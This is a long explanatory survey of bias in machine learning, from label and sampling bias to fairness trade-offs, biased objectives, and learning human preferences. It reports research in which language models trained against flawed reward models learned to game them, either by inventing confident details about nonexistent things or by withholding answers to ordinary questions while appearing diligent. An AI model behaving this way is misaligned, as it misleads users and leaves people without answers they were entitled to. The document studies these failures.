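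Requiring equal acceptance rates, known as demographic parity, can fail even when the features perfectly identify who is qualified. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of group B's qualified members are missing from the records. The best rule then accepts half of the people recorded in group A but only a third of those recorded in group B, so the constraint rules it out. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out conditions under which this constraint recovers the right rule. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, showed how to equalise acceptance rates between known groups by adjusting a finished model's decisions, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. But they measure accuracy against the labels in the data, so their method achieves a chosen rate without trying to recover the true labels.

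Another approach, reweighting, makes some examples count more than others in the loss. In the example with missing applicants, the records contain equal numbers of positives and negatives in group A, but 100 positives and 300 negatives in group B. Counting each of group B's positives three times makes its totals equal too. It also restores the original numbers on each side of the cut-off, with 200 positives and 100 negatives above it and 100 positives and 200 negatives below it.

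Reweighting also corrects labelling bias, but it can fail when people are missing from the data as well. In an example from Blum and Stangl, 200 of the 800 people in group B are qualified. Managers wrongly label half of those 200 as unqualified, and two thirds of the 600 unqualified people are missing from the records. That leaves 400 people, 100 of them with a positive label. The share of positives is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels go uncorrected. Requiring equal opportunity still recovers the right rule.

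*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) extends reweighting to several standards of fairness. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels meet the chosen standard and that the biased labeller departs from them as little as possible for a given amount of bias. Under demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Under equal opportunity or equalised odds, the factor also depends on how likely the person truly is to be qualified. Their algorithm trains a model, checks how far it is from meeting the standard, adjusts the weights, and trains again. At the invented company, where managers hired 60% of applicants without gaps and 30% of comparable applicants with them, counting each hired applicant with a gap 3.5 times would raise the score for applicants with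 gaps from 0.3 to 0.6. Reweighting leaves the recorded labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because a court might treat altered labels as falsified data.

### The premise that the groups are alike

These corrections all rely on comparing groups. Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each is truly qualified. (This also avoids the conflicts between fairness standards that arise when base rates differ.) The biased records cannot confirm this assumption. In the example, the records show that a quarter of group B is qualified, compared with half of group A. One would expect these figures if the groups were alike and two thirds of group B's qualified members were missing from the records, but also if the records were complete and only a quarter of group B was qualified. In the second case, rejecting all of group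 B would make the fewest errors, and the constraint would make the company accept 100 unqualified applicants to accept 67 qualified ones.

Support for the premise has to come from outside the training data. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the premise may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups even though the groups commit them at similar rates. Someone who knows this can treat the difference in arrests as bias.

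Later work still needed a premise, but a weaker one. Sharma and Deshpande first kept the assumption of equal base rates but allowed η to vary from person to person. They also showed that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. Their most general result covers any population and any set of candidate rules, as long as the best candidate satisfies equal opportunity in the true population and meets a robustness condition.

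Unequal base rates are therefore not always a problem. If the features identify the qualified perfectly, the best rule accepts every qualified person in both groups. But with less informative features, even a modest difference in base rates can matter. Suppose the best rule is again wrong about a third of the people it accepts and a third of those it rejects, but accepts half of group A and only a quarter of group B. The base rates are then 50% and 42%, and the rule accepts 67% of the qualified people in group A but only 40% of those in group B, which breaks the equal opportunity constraint. Sharma and Deshpande proved that this constraint allows exactly the same rules on the biased records as in the true population, so constrained training would miss the best rule here even with unbiased data.

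### Biases that the examples cannot separate

The methods above assume that someone knows which attribute is the source of the bias. Even then, the records must contain enough cases in which the attribute and the label do not go together. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, proved a limit that applies to every method of removing an attribute from a model:

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(Z;A)+H(Y\mid A)$$

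Y is the label, A is the attribute, and Z is the set of features that the model extracts from its input. I(Z;Y) and I(Z;A) measure, in bits, how much information the features give about the label and the attribute, respectively. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. The reasoning is that any information the features give about the label either overlaps with the attribute or concerns what the attribute leaves uncertain, and the second part cannot exceed H(Y|A).

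Suppose half of a classifier's training pictures show snowmobiles, and checking for snow gives the right label 95% of the time, both for pictures with a snowmobile and for pictures without one. Determining the label takes one bit of information. Features that reveal nothing about the snow can supply at most 0.29 bits of it. If snow gives the right label 99% of the time, they can supply at most 0.08 bits. If snow always gives the right label, they supply nothing, and a model that uses only these features can only guess.

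The limit affects good rules as well as bad ones. A rule based on the machine's shape may identify every snowmobile correctly, but in these pictures shape also predicts snow well. A method that removes everything related to snow will therefore remove the shape too.

Li and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own colour, with some random variation, and then tested the trained models on randomly coloured digits. Earlier studies had used a colour variance between 0.02 and 0.05, where methods for removing the bias clearly beat ordinary training. At lower variance, where colour predicts the digit more reliably, their advantage shrank until each method did no better than ordinary training. Li and colleagues' own method kept its advantage at lower variance than the others, but it avoided this failure altogether only when they also supplied data from what they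 call a universal distribution. Such strong associations occur in practice. In one set of brain scans for diagnosing HIV, the patients with the virus were much older than those without it, so age predicted the diagnosis.

Correcting bias is even harder when nobody has identified the attribute involved. Equal opportunity and reweighting both require knowing who belongs to which group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) points out that inputs and labels alone may not reveal which cue a model should use. For example, if every snowmobile in the training set stands on snow, the data don't show whether the model should rely on the snowmobile or the snow.

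Some methods try to infer the unwanted cue. LfF, a method Li and colleagues describe, trains two models at once. The first concentrates on patterns that are easy to learn, and the second gives less weight to examples that the first classifies with confidence. If the first model learns to rely on snow, the second gives more weight to the few snowmobiles on grass. This works when the unwanted cue is easier to learn than the right one, an assumption that can't be checked from the data. If shape were easier to learn than snow, the method would steer the second model away from shape. Wrongly labelled pictures would also be hard for the first model to classify, so the second would give them more weight.

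Search engines face a related problem even though they know exactly where each result appeared. People click on results near the top of a page partly because they see them first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, start from the standard model of clicking:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{relevant})$$

The chance that somebody sees a result depends on "bias factors" such as its position, while relevance depends on the result and the query. A click rate of 30% could mean that everyone saw the result and it was relevant to 30% of them, or that half saw it and it was relevant to 60% of those who did. Ranking requires only the relative relevance of results, so it would not matter if every estimate were wrong by the same factor. But comparing results from two positions requires knowing how much more often people see one position than the other.

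The data can show how often people see second place relative to first if the same result has appeared in both. If people click on it 30% of the time in first place and 15% in second, they see second place half as often. Chen and colleagues turned this into an exact test. Each bias factor, such as position, is a dot, and two dots are joined if some result has appeared under both. The data determine relative relevance if and only if all the dots are connected, directly or through other dots. If the dots form separate groups, no number of clicks will show how results in one group compare with those in another.

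TianGong-ST, a large dataset of real searches, failed the test badly. When bias was described by both position and result type, the dataset had 20,704 bias factors in 2,900 disconnected pieces. The number of bias factors is part of the problem. Two other search datasets passed when position was the only factor, but failed once Chen and colleagues added random "context types", 20 to one and 200 to the other. A finer description of the bias may be more realistic, but it spreads the same data over more unknown quantities.

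The model's fit to the data does not reveal the failure. In a simulation with two disconnected pieces, a standard method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its estimates of relevance had a correlation of only 0.71 with the true values. Showing one result in a new position joined the pieces and raised the correlation to 1.00. Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that people see two similar positions equally often, which required no new data and raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.975. On larger and more realistic datasets, the same assumption improved the rankings only slightly.

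### Using variation between settings

New information can come from comparing places where the truth is the same but the bias differs. Suppose two of the company's offices receive equally good applicants with employment gaps, and managers in one hire 30% of them while managers in the other hire 45%. If managers sometimes reject qualified applicants but never hire unqualified ones, at least 45% are qualified, and the stricter office rejects at least a third of its qualified applicants. The comparison cannot show whether the more lenient office is fair, since it may be rejecting qualified applicants too.

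With more settings and stronger assumptions, a method can separate the bias completely. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually in deserts. It uses an earlier theorem about when a model can separate the animal from its background. The theorem requires that the animals look the same in every setting while the backgrounds vary. If the background has ten independent features, it requires at least eleven settings that change them in sufficiently different ways, and extra pictures from one setting cannot replace a missing setting.

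A bias can still be useful once it has been separated out. When a blurred picture makes the animal hard to identify, a sandy background is good evidence for a camel. Li and colleagues therefore keep the background and adjust how they use it in each setting. Their method did better on standard tests than methods that rely on the animal alone. Adjusting to the setting is less suitable for hiring, where a company may want to ignore an employment gap even if it predicts managers' decisions in every office.

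### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

A trusted sample, a small set of examples known to be free of the bias, requires fewer assumptions about how the bias arose. Suppose the company asks independent assessors to evaluate 400 randomly chosen applicants with employment gaps. They find that 60% are qualified, although managers hired only 30% of the 400. The company can then estimate the true rate of qualified applicants, without knowing why the managers made mistakes, by adding the average difference between the two judgements in the sample to the managers' hiring rate in all its records.

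How much the old records help depends on how often they are right. If the managers wrongly rejected 30% of the applicants and made no other mistakes, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, barely better than the 4.8 points from the 400 assessments alone. If the managers had been wrong about only 5% of the applicants, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points, which would take roughly 2,000 assessments to match without the old records. The trusted sample must also be representative. If the company let people volunteer for assessment, Meng's formula would apply to that sample too.

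Developers of language models face the same choice when they use AI judges for preference tuning. An AI judge is cheap but may prefer longer answers, the first answer it sees, or answers like its own. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine many such judgements with a few reliable ones. They build on direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the judges' choices. Their corrected loss is

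$$\hat L(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI set}}\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{trusted set}}w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

Here π is the language model in training, ẑ is the AI judge's choice between two answers, and z is the trusted choice. The first sum is the ordinary loss on the N comparisons that only the AI judged. The second uses n comparisons with both kinds of judgement to estimate how much the AI's mistakes distort the loss, and the formula subtracts this estimate. The weights w correct for differences between the answers in the two sets. Simply mixing the trusted judgements with the AI's would leave most of the distortion, because the AI's judgements far outnumber the trusted ones.

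Xia and colleagues tested the method by building a different bias into the AI judge for each of three tasks. By default, 20% of the comparisons had trusted labels. The win rates show how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer:

| Task | Built-in bias of the AI judge | Judge's agreement with trusted labels | Win rate with mixed labels | Win rate with correction | Win rate with only trusted labels |
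|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Prefers the first answer | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Prefers longer answers | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Prefers answers like its own | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed a little over half of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels for film reviews, and about a third for the other tasks. On summaries, it also helped when only 5% of the comparisons had trusted labels, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. The gain in dialogue is less certain, because each dialogue win rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. All the margins come from a single training run, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

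A second method, which estimates preferences directly, was less reliable. Xia and colleagues also scored the summaries with an OpenAI model not used in training. With 30% trusted labels, the second method had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 68.8% for the same kind of training without correction. A version that gave the trusted labels extra influence reached 71.9%.

The trusted labels in these tests came from models rather than people. A sentiment model supplied them for the film reviews, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue. The experiments therefore show that a small sample of trusted labels can move a language model towards the preferences of a chosen source and away from those of a biased judge. If the chosen source also prefers longer answers, the correction will teach the model that preference.

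## Objective bias: when training rewards the wrong thing

In June 2020 somebody gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones. It produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." As The Gradient recounts, LeCun then listed several other causes, including the objective and the way people use a system. He still held that data was the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features instead of relying on hand-designed ones. VentureBeat reports that he said the bias in PULSE came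 from the data.

The evidence on PULSE gives LeCun a good case. The program uses StyleGAN, a neural network that generates faces, trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, asked people to classify 1,000 of those photographs by race, and 69% of the answers were white and 4% Black. They also trained generators on sets of faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white. Each generator reproduced the proportions of its training set to within the margin of error. The program's developers, in *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), also attributed the bias to StyleGAN. They had changed the region in which the program searches for a face and started the search from many random points, and neither change seemed to matter.

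Gebru's side can point to steps that come after training. People who use face generators often apply truncation, which improves picture quality by pulling every face towards the average. When Maluleke and colleagues applied strong truncation to a generator trained on the Flickr photographs, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero. With a generator trained mostly on Black faces, truncation favoured Black faces, so in both cases it shrank whichever group was the minority in the training data. The method of search may matter too. In a news report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann said he got more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN and the same picture of Obama by starting the search from different places. This conflicts with the developers' test, and nobody seems to have resolved the disagreement.

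PULSE's objective is also a problem, because the program looks for any realistic face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. At the largest enlargement it generates 4,096 pixels for each one it receives, so a great many faces fit, and nothing in the objective favours the face of the person in the photograph. Even with a generator trained on a perfectly balanced set, PULSE would turn a blurred photograph of Obama into a stranger's face, though perhaps less often a white one.

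Gebru also argued more broadly that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". Loukides (2020), in *Power, Harms, and Data*, agrees that the training set was a problem but points out that people pixelate faces to protect someone's identity, so a version of PULSE that worked equally well for everyone would be a greater threat to privacy. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a case with no faulty data to correct. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

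Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model's design can add to harm, and that changing the design may take less work than collecting comprehensive data.

LeCun was probably right about why PULSE's faces were mostly white. But fixing the data, which he proposed as the general way to deal with bias, doesn't help when the data are accurate and the objective is wrong.

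### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such system's inputs, scores and objective, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

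The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average, and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

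This was because hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible explanations, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the cause, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

A simulation measured the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

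They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
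| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the target with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

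Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients doctors enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The new target, a count of recorded conditions, is better but still a proxy. It could understate how ill Black patients are, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues chose to measure health because they knew what the programme was for, which they could not have learned from the claims data.

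### How more accurate predictions can make the bias worse

Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would both cost $8,000 a year. A model that predicts costs perfectly would therefore rank them equally, even though the Black patient is sicker.

A cruder model might rank patients by illness more accurately. If it knew only how many conditions each patient had, it would predict the same cost per condition for everyone and so rank sicker patients higher. If the developers added postcodes and records of past appointments, the model could predict which patients tend to receive less care. Its cost predictions would improve, but the Black patient would drop from first place to a tie, and developers who measured only the error in predicted cost would think the model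 had got better.

The same can happen with any proxy that tracks the goal better for some people than for others. Adding records or using a more flexible model improves predictions of the proxy, and the ranking then reflects more of the difference between the proxy and the goal.

### When the average outweighs a minority

An objective can also go wrong in the way it combines errors. Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections gives applicants a written test in English. Among those with middling marks, 30% of native speakers are qualified, but 70% of the others are, because the test understates their ability. The model sees only the marks, so it must give all of these people the same score s. If nine in ten are native speakers, the average squared loss is smallest at

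$$s=0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7=0.34$$

The figure of 0.34 is 4 points too high for native speakers and 36 points too low for everyone else. Every label is correct, and adding a million applicants in the same proportions would not change the figure.

The company could instead minimise the loss of whichever group fares worst. With L_g as the average loss in group g, and r_g as that group's share of the applicants, the two objectives are

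$$\min_f\sum_g r_g\,L_g(f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_f\max_g L_g(f)$$

The second gives s = 0.5, which is 20 points off for both groups. It raises the average loss from about 0.22 to 0.25, so the company must decide whether the smaller group's gain is worth the larger group's loss.

During the PULSE dispute, LeCun suggested making each category equally frequent in training, which also gives 0.5 in this example. This is equivalent to counting each non-native speaker nine times in the loss, so the same change can be described as either a correction to the data or a new objective. Another researcher made much the same point in reply to LeCun, writing that equalising frequencies is "also an algorithmic choice".

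If a group has the highest loss because its labels are unreliable, minimising the worst group's loss would concentrate training on fitting those bad labels. A large neural network may also fit every training example perfectly. Both objectives are then zero, so choosing between them makes no difference unless something limits the fit. The conflict disappears if the model's input includes whether someone is a native speaker, since the model can then give one group 0.3 and the other 0.7. However, the company may be unwilling to use that information, or the law may forbid it.

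The formula used to measure error also affects the result. Menon and colleagues show that a program trained to minimise squared error on faces will produce the average of all the faces that fit the blurred picture. If 70% of those faces have a brightness of 0.8 at some point and 30% have a brightness of 0.3, squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.65. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8, so the minority has no influence on the result. One participant in the dispute predicted that absolute error might produce more Black faces. He was right that changing the formula can change the result with the same data, but in this simple case absolute error makes the result worse for the minority.

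### When optimisation pulls the proxy and the goal apart

A proxy can be accurate on ordinary cases but become misleading once training pushes towards high scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which three answers to a question have true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

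This may do little harm while the worst answer is rare. Suppose a language model starts by giving the three answers with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. If somebody draws pairs of different answers from it, the reward model ranks about 96% of the pairs correctly. Preference tuning then maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective is

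$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Working through the numbers gives:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Average reward | Average true quality | Probability of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 52% |
| 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.40 | almost 100% |

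Reward rises throughout training. At first, training helps by making the mediocre second answer less likely. Once that answer has almost disappeared, the model can earn more reward only by giving the worst answer more often.

An error in a proxy is harmful when it makes bad answers score higher than good ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no damage. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that optimisation changes which answers the reward model scores. Harmful errors are therefore hard to find beforehand, because a test on the starting model's answers includes few like those that training will later produce.

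*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Its researchers trained other reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against them, and tracked the gold score. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, measured by the same formula as in the penalty, the gold score followed a curve of the form

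$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. The score rises until d = a/2b and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term "overoptimization" for the falling part, where more proxy reward means less true reward.

Newer training methods show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from a different source and had both this judge and a stronger one mark the answers. On medicine, the stronger judge's mark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's mark climbed to 72%. On science, the stronger judge's mark fell about 22 points from its peak. Some criteria were general, such as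 "well-organized", which a model can satisfy with a tidy bulleted summary whatever the content. The stronger judge is also an AI model and may have biases, but being too harsh by a fixed amount would not explain the decline.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, against weaker reward models and defined quality as the average score from two strong ones. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

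The models learned different behaviours depending on which mistakes their reward model made. Wang and colleagues asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. One reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, gave higher scores to confident details. Language models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. The other reward model, built on Meta's Llama, gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against that one invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. One model's share of correct answers to those ordinary questions fell from 35% to 2%.

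More training comparisons would have brought the weaker reward models in this experiment closer to the standard of quality, because the same two strong models set that standard and labelled the comparisons. But human judges may prefer confident answers. If they do, more of their judgements would teach a reward model that preference more precisely, and stronger optimisation would exploit it further.

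Some changes to training reduce the damage. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earned a reward. Leaving out half reduced the larger model's drop on science from 21.5 points to 16.4. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the reward on some answers with the quality score, and added a penalty if the reward had been much too high. For the same expected penalty, checking 20% of answers gave a win rate about 4 points higher than checking 2%. Checks like these require a better judge than the one used in training, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments the better judge cost 20 times as much.

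### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

A developer who wants to remove bias from an objective must also decide what counts as unbiased. COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, nearly met one standard of fairness but failed another. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two standards conflict.

Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, and the program gives a high-risk rating to a share t of those who will. For every 100 people in the group, that is 100pt correct high-risk ratings. Let v be the predictive value, the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be correct. The number of wrong high-risk ratings must then be 100pt(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the 100(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

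$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times t$$

If two groups have the same v and t but different base rates p, their false-positive rates must differ unless the program's high-risk ratings are always right or always wrong.

In the counts that Leavy and colleagues reproduce, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS rated 72% of the Black reoffenders and 52% of the white ones high-risk. With the predictive values of 63% and 59%, the formula gives

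$$\text{Black: }1.06\times0.59\times0.72\approx0.45\qquad\text{white: }0.65\times0.69\times0.52\approx0.23$$

which are the false-positive rates in the table. The difference in base rates does not account for the whole gap. If COMPAS had had a predictive value of 61% for both groups and had identified 62% of the reoffenders in each, the false-positive rates would have been 42% and 26%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS missed far more of the white reoffenders (48%) than of the Black ones (28%).

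Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a score is calibrated, meaning that among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend, whatever their group. The average score in each group then equals its base rate. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y that of people who do, then

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

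Treating the groups alike would require x and y to be the same in both. The left side of the second equation would then be the same for both groups, but the right side would differ. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

The conflict therefore disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it shrinks as the base rates converge or prediction improves. If a program had a predictive value of 90% and identified 90% of reoffenders in both groups, the false-positive rates at these base rates would be about 11% and 6%. Unlike the problem of a faulty proxy, this one shrinks with more informative data.

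The base rates may also be wrong. Records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest, and if the police watch one group more closely, the true rates may be closer together than the recorded ones. The table cannot show whether they are, for the same reason that the invented company's records could not show how many rejected applicants were qualified.

Approximate compromises are possible too. The table below keeps the recorded base rates and assumes that a program identifies 62% of the reoffenders in each group:

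| Choice | Predictive value, Black | Predictive value, white | False-positive rate, Black | False-positive rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal predictive values | 61% | 61% | 42% | 26% |
| Compromise | 63.5% | 57.5% | 38% | 30% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 66% | 54% | 34% | 34% |

These combinations are arithmetically possible, though COMPAS may not be accurate enough to achieve all of them. All three rows satisfy equal opportunity, the constraint that could sometimes recover the right rule from biased records. Leavy and colleagues suggest making an acceptable trade-off between the standards a constraint in training. Somebody still has to choose the trade-off, for example by deciding how much worse it is to detain a person who would not have reoffended than to release one who will.

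### Political neutrality in language models

There are many other definitions of fairness. *AI can be objective/unbiased*, from AI Myths, describes a tutorial in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined 21 of them and argued that choosing between them is a political question. Companies face a similar choice when they try to make a chatbot politically neutral.

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. An AI judge marked each answer for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's position, dismissing it, and refusing to answer without good reason. A month later Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political positions. An AI judge checked whether the two answers were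 equally helpful and thorough. The test also measured how often the model acknowledged opposing arguments and how often it refused.

The two tests can give different results. A chatbot that endorses whichever side the user takes may produce paired answers that look equally helpful, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for inflaming users' positions and offering its own opinions. An accurate chatbot's paired answers may look uneven when the evidence on a topic strongly favours one side, because it may write a stronger case for that side.

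An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, it must be nonpartisan, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, but people who regard these as a matter of fairness would say the order itself is not neutral.

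In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compare models with one another to avoid defining neutrality. They ask eight systems the same questions and measure how far each one's answers differ from the others'. In one version, an AI judge scores every answer for evasiveness and slant, and a model's deviation on a question is its score minus the median score of the rest. To examine reports of censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, they ask 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. They test both DeepSeek's own service and a copy hosted by Amazon, which can help separate the model's behaviour from restrictions that DeepSeek adds to its service.

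This kind of test can show that one company's model is unusual even if people disagree about the right answers. It cannot detect a slant that all the models share, and a model that was accurate where the rest were wrong would look biased.

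## Whether the right objective can be learned from people

Obermeyer and colleagues could replace a biased target with a better one because they knew what the hospital's programme was for. Most goals are harder to write down, so researchers have tried to build systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, rather than for behaviour that earns a given reward as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

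This requires a model of how people turn their wants into actions. The simplest model assumes that they always choose the best option, in which case anybody who forgets an umbrella must have wanted to get wet. Most methods allow for mistakes. The most common way is to assume "Boltzmann rationality", under which people choose better options more often:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

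Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If someone has cake for dessert on 73% of days and fruit on the others, and β is 1, then cake is worth one point more to them than fruit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another common model, in which people also favour plans that leave room for error, so they might choose a direct train over a slightly faster journey with tight connections.

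These models treat mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 95% of occasions, the formula scores smoking about three points higher than not smoking. Observing the smoker for longer makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

A system might try to learn how people err at the same time as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

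$$p(R)=\pi$$

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The system observes only the person's policy, π. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

Suppose someone eats cake every day. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Reward | Planner | How to help |
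|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake | Cake is good | Always picks the best option | Buy more cake |
| Wants nothing | Everything is worth zero | Eats cake whatever the reward is | Nothing makes any difference |
| Hates cake and always chooses badly | Cake is bad | Always picks the worst option | Hide the cake |

More observation does not help, because all three readings predict cake again tomorrow and Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged. The problem remains even if the system knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Asking the person does not help either, since an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses badly might always answer wrongly.

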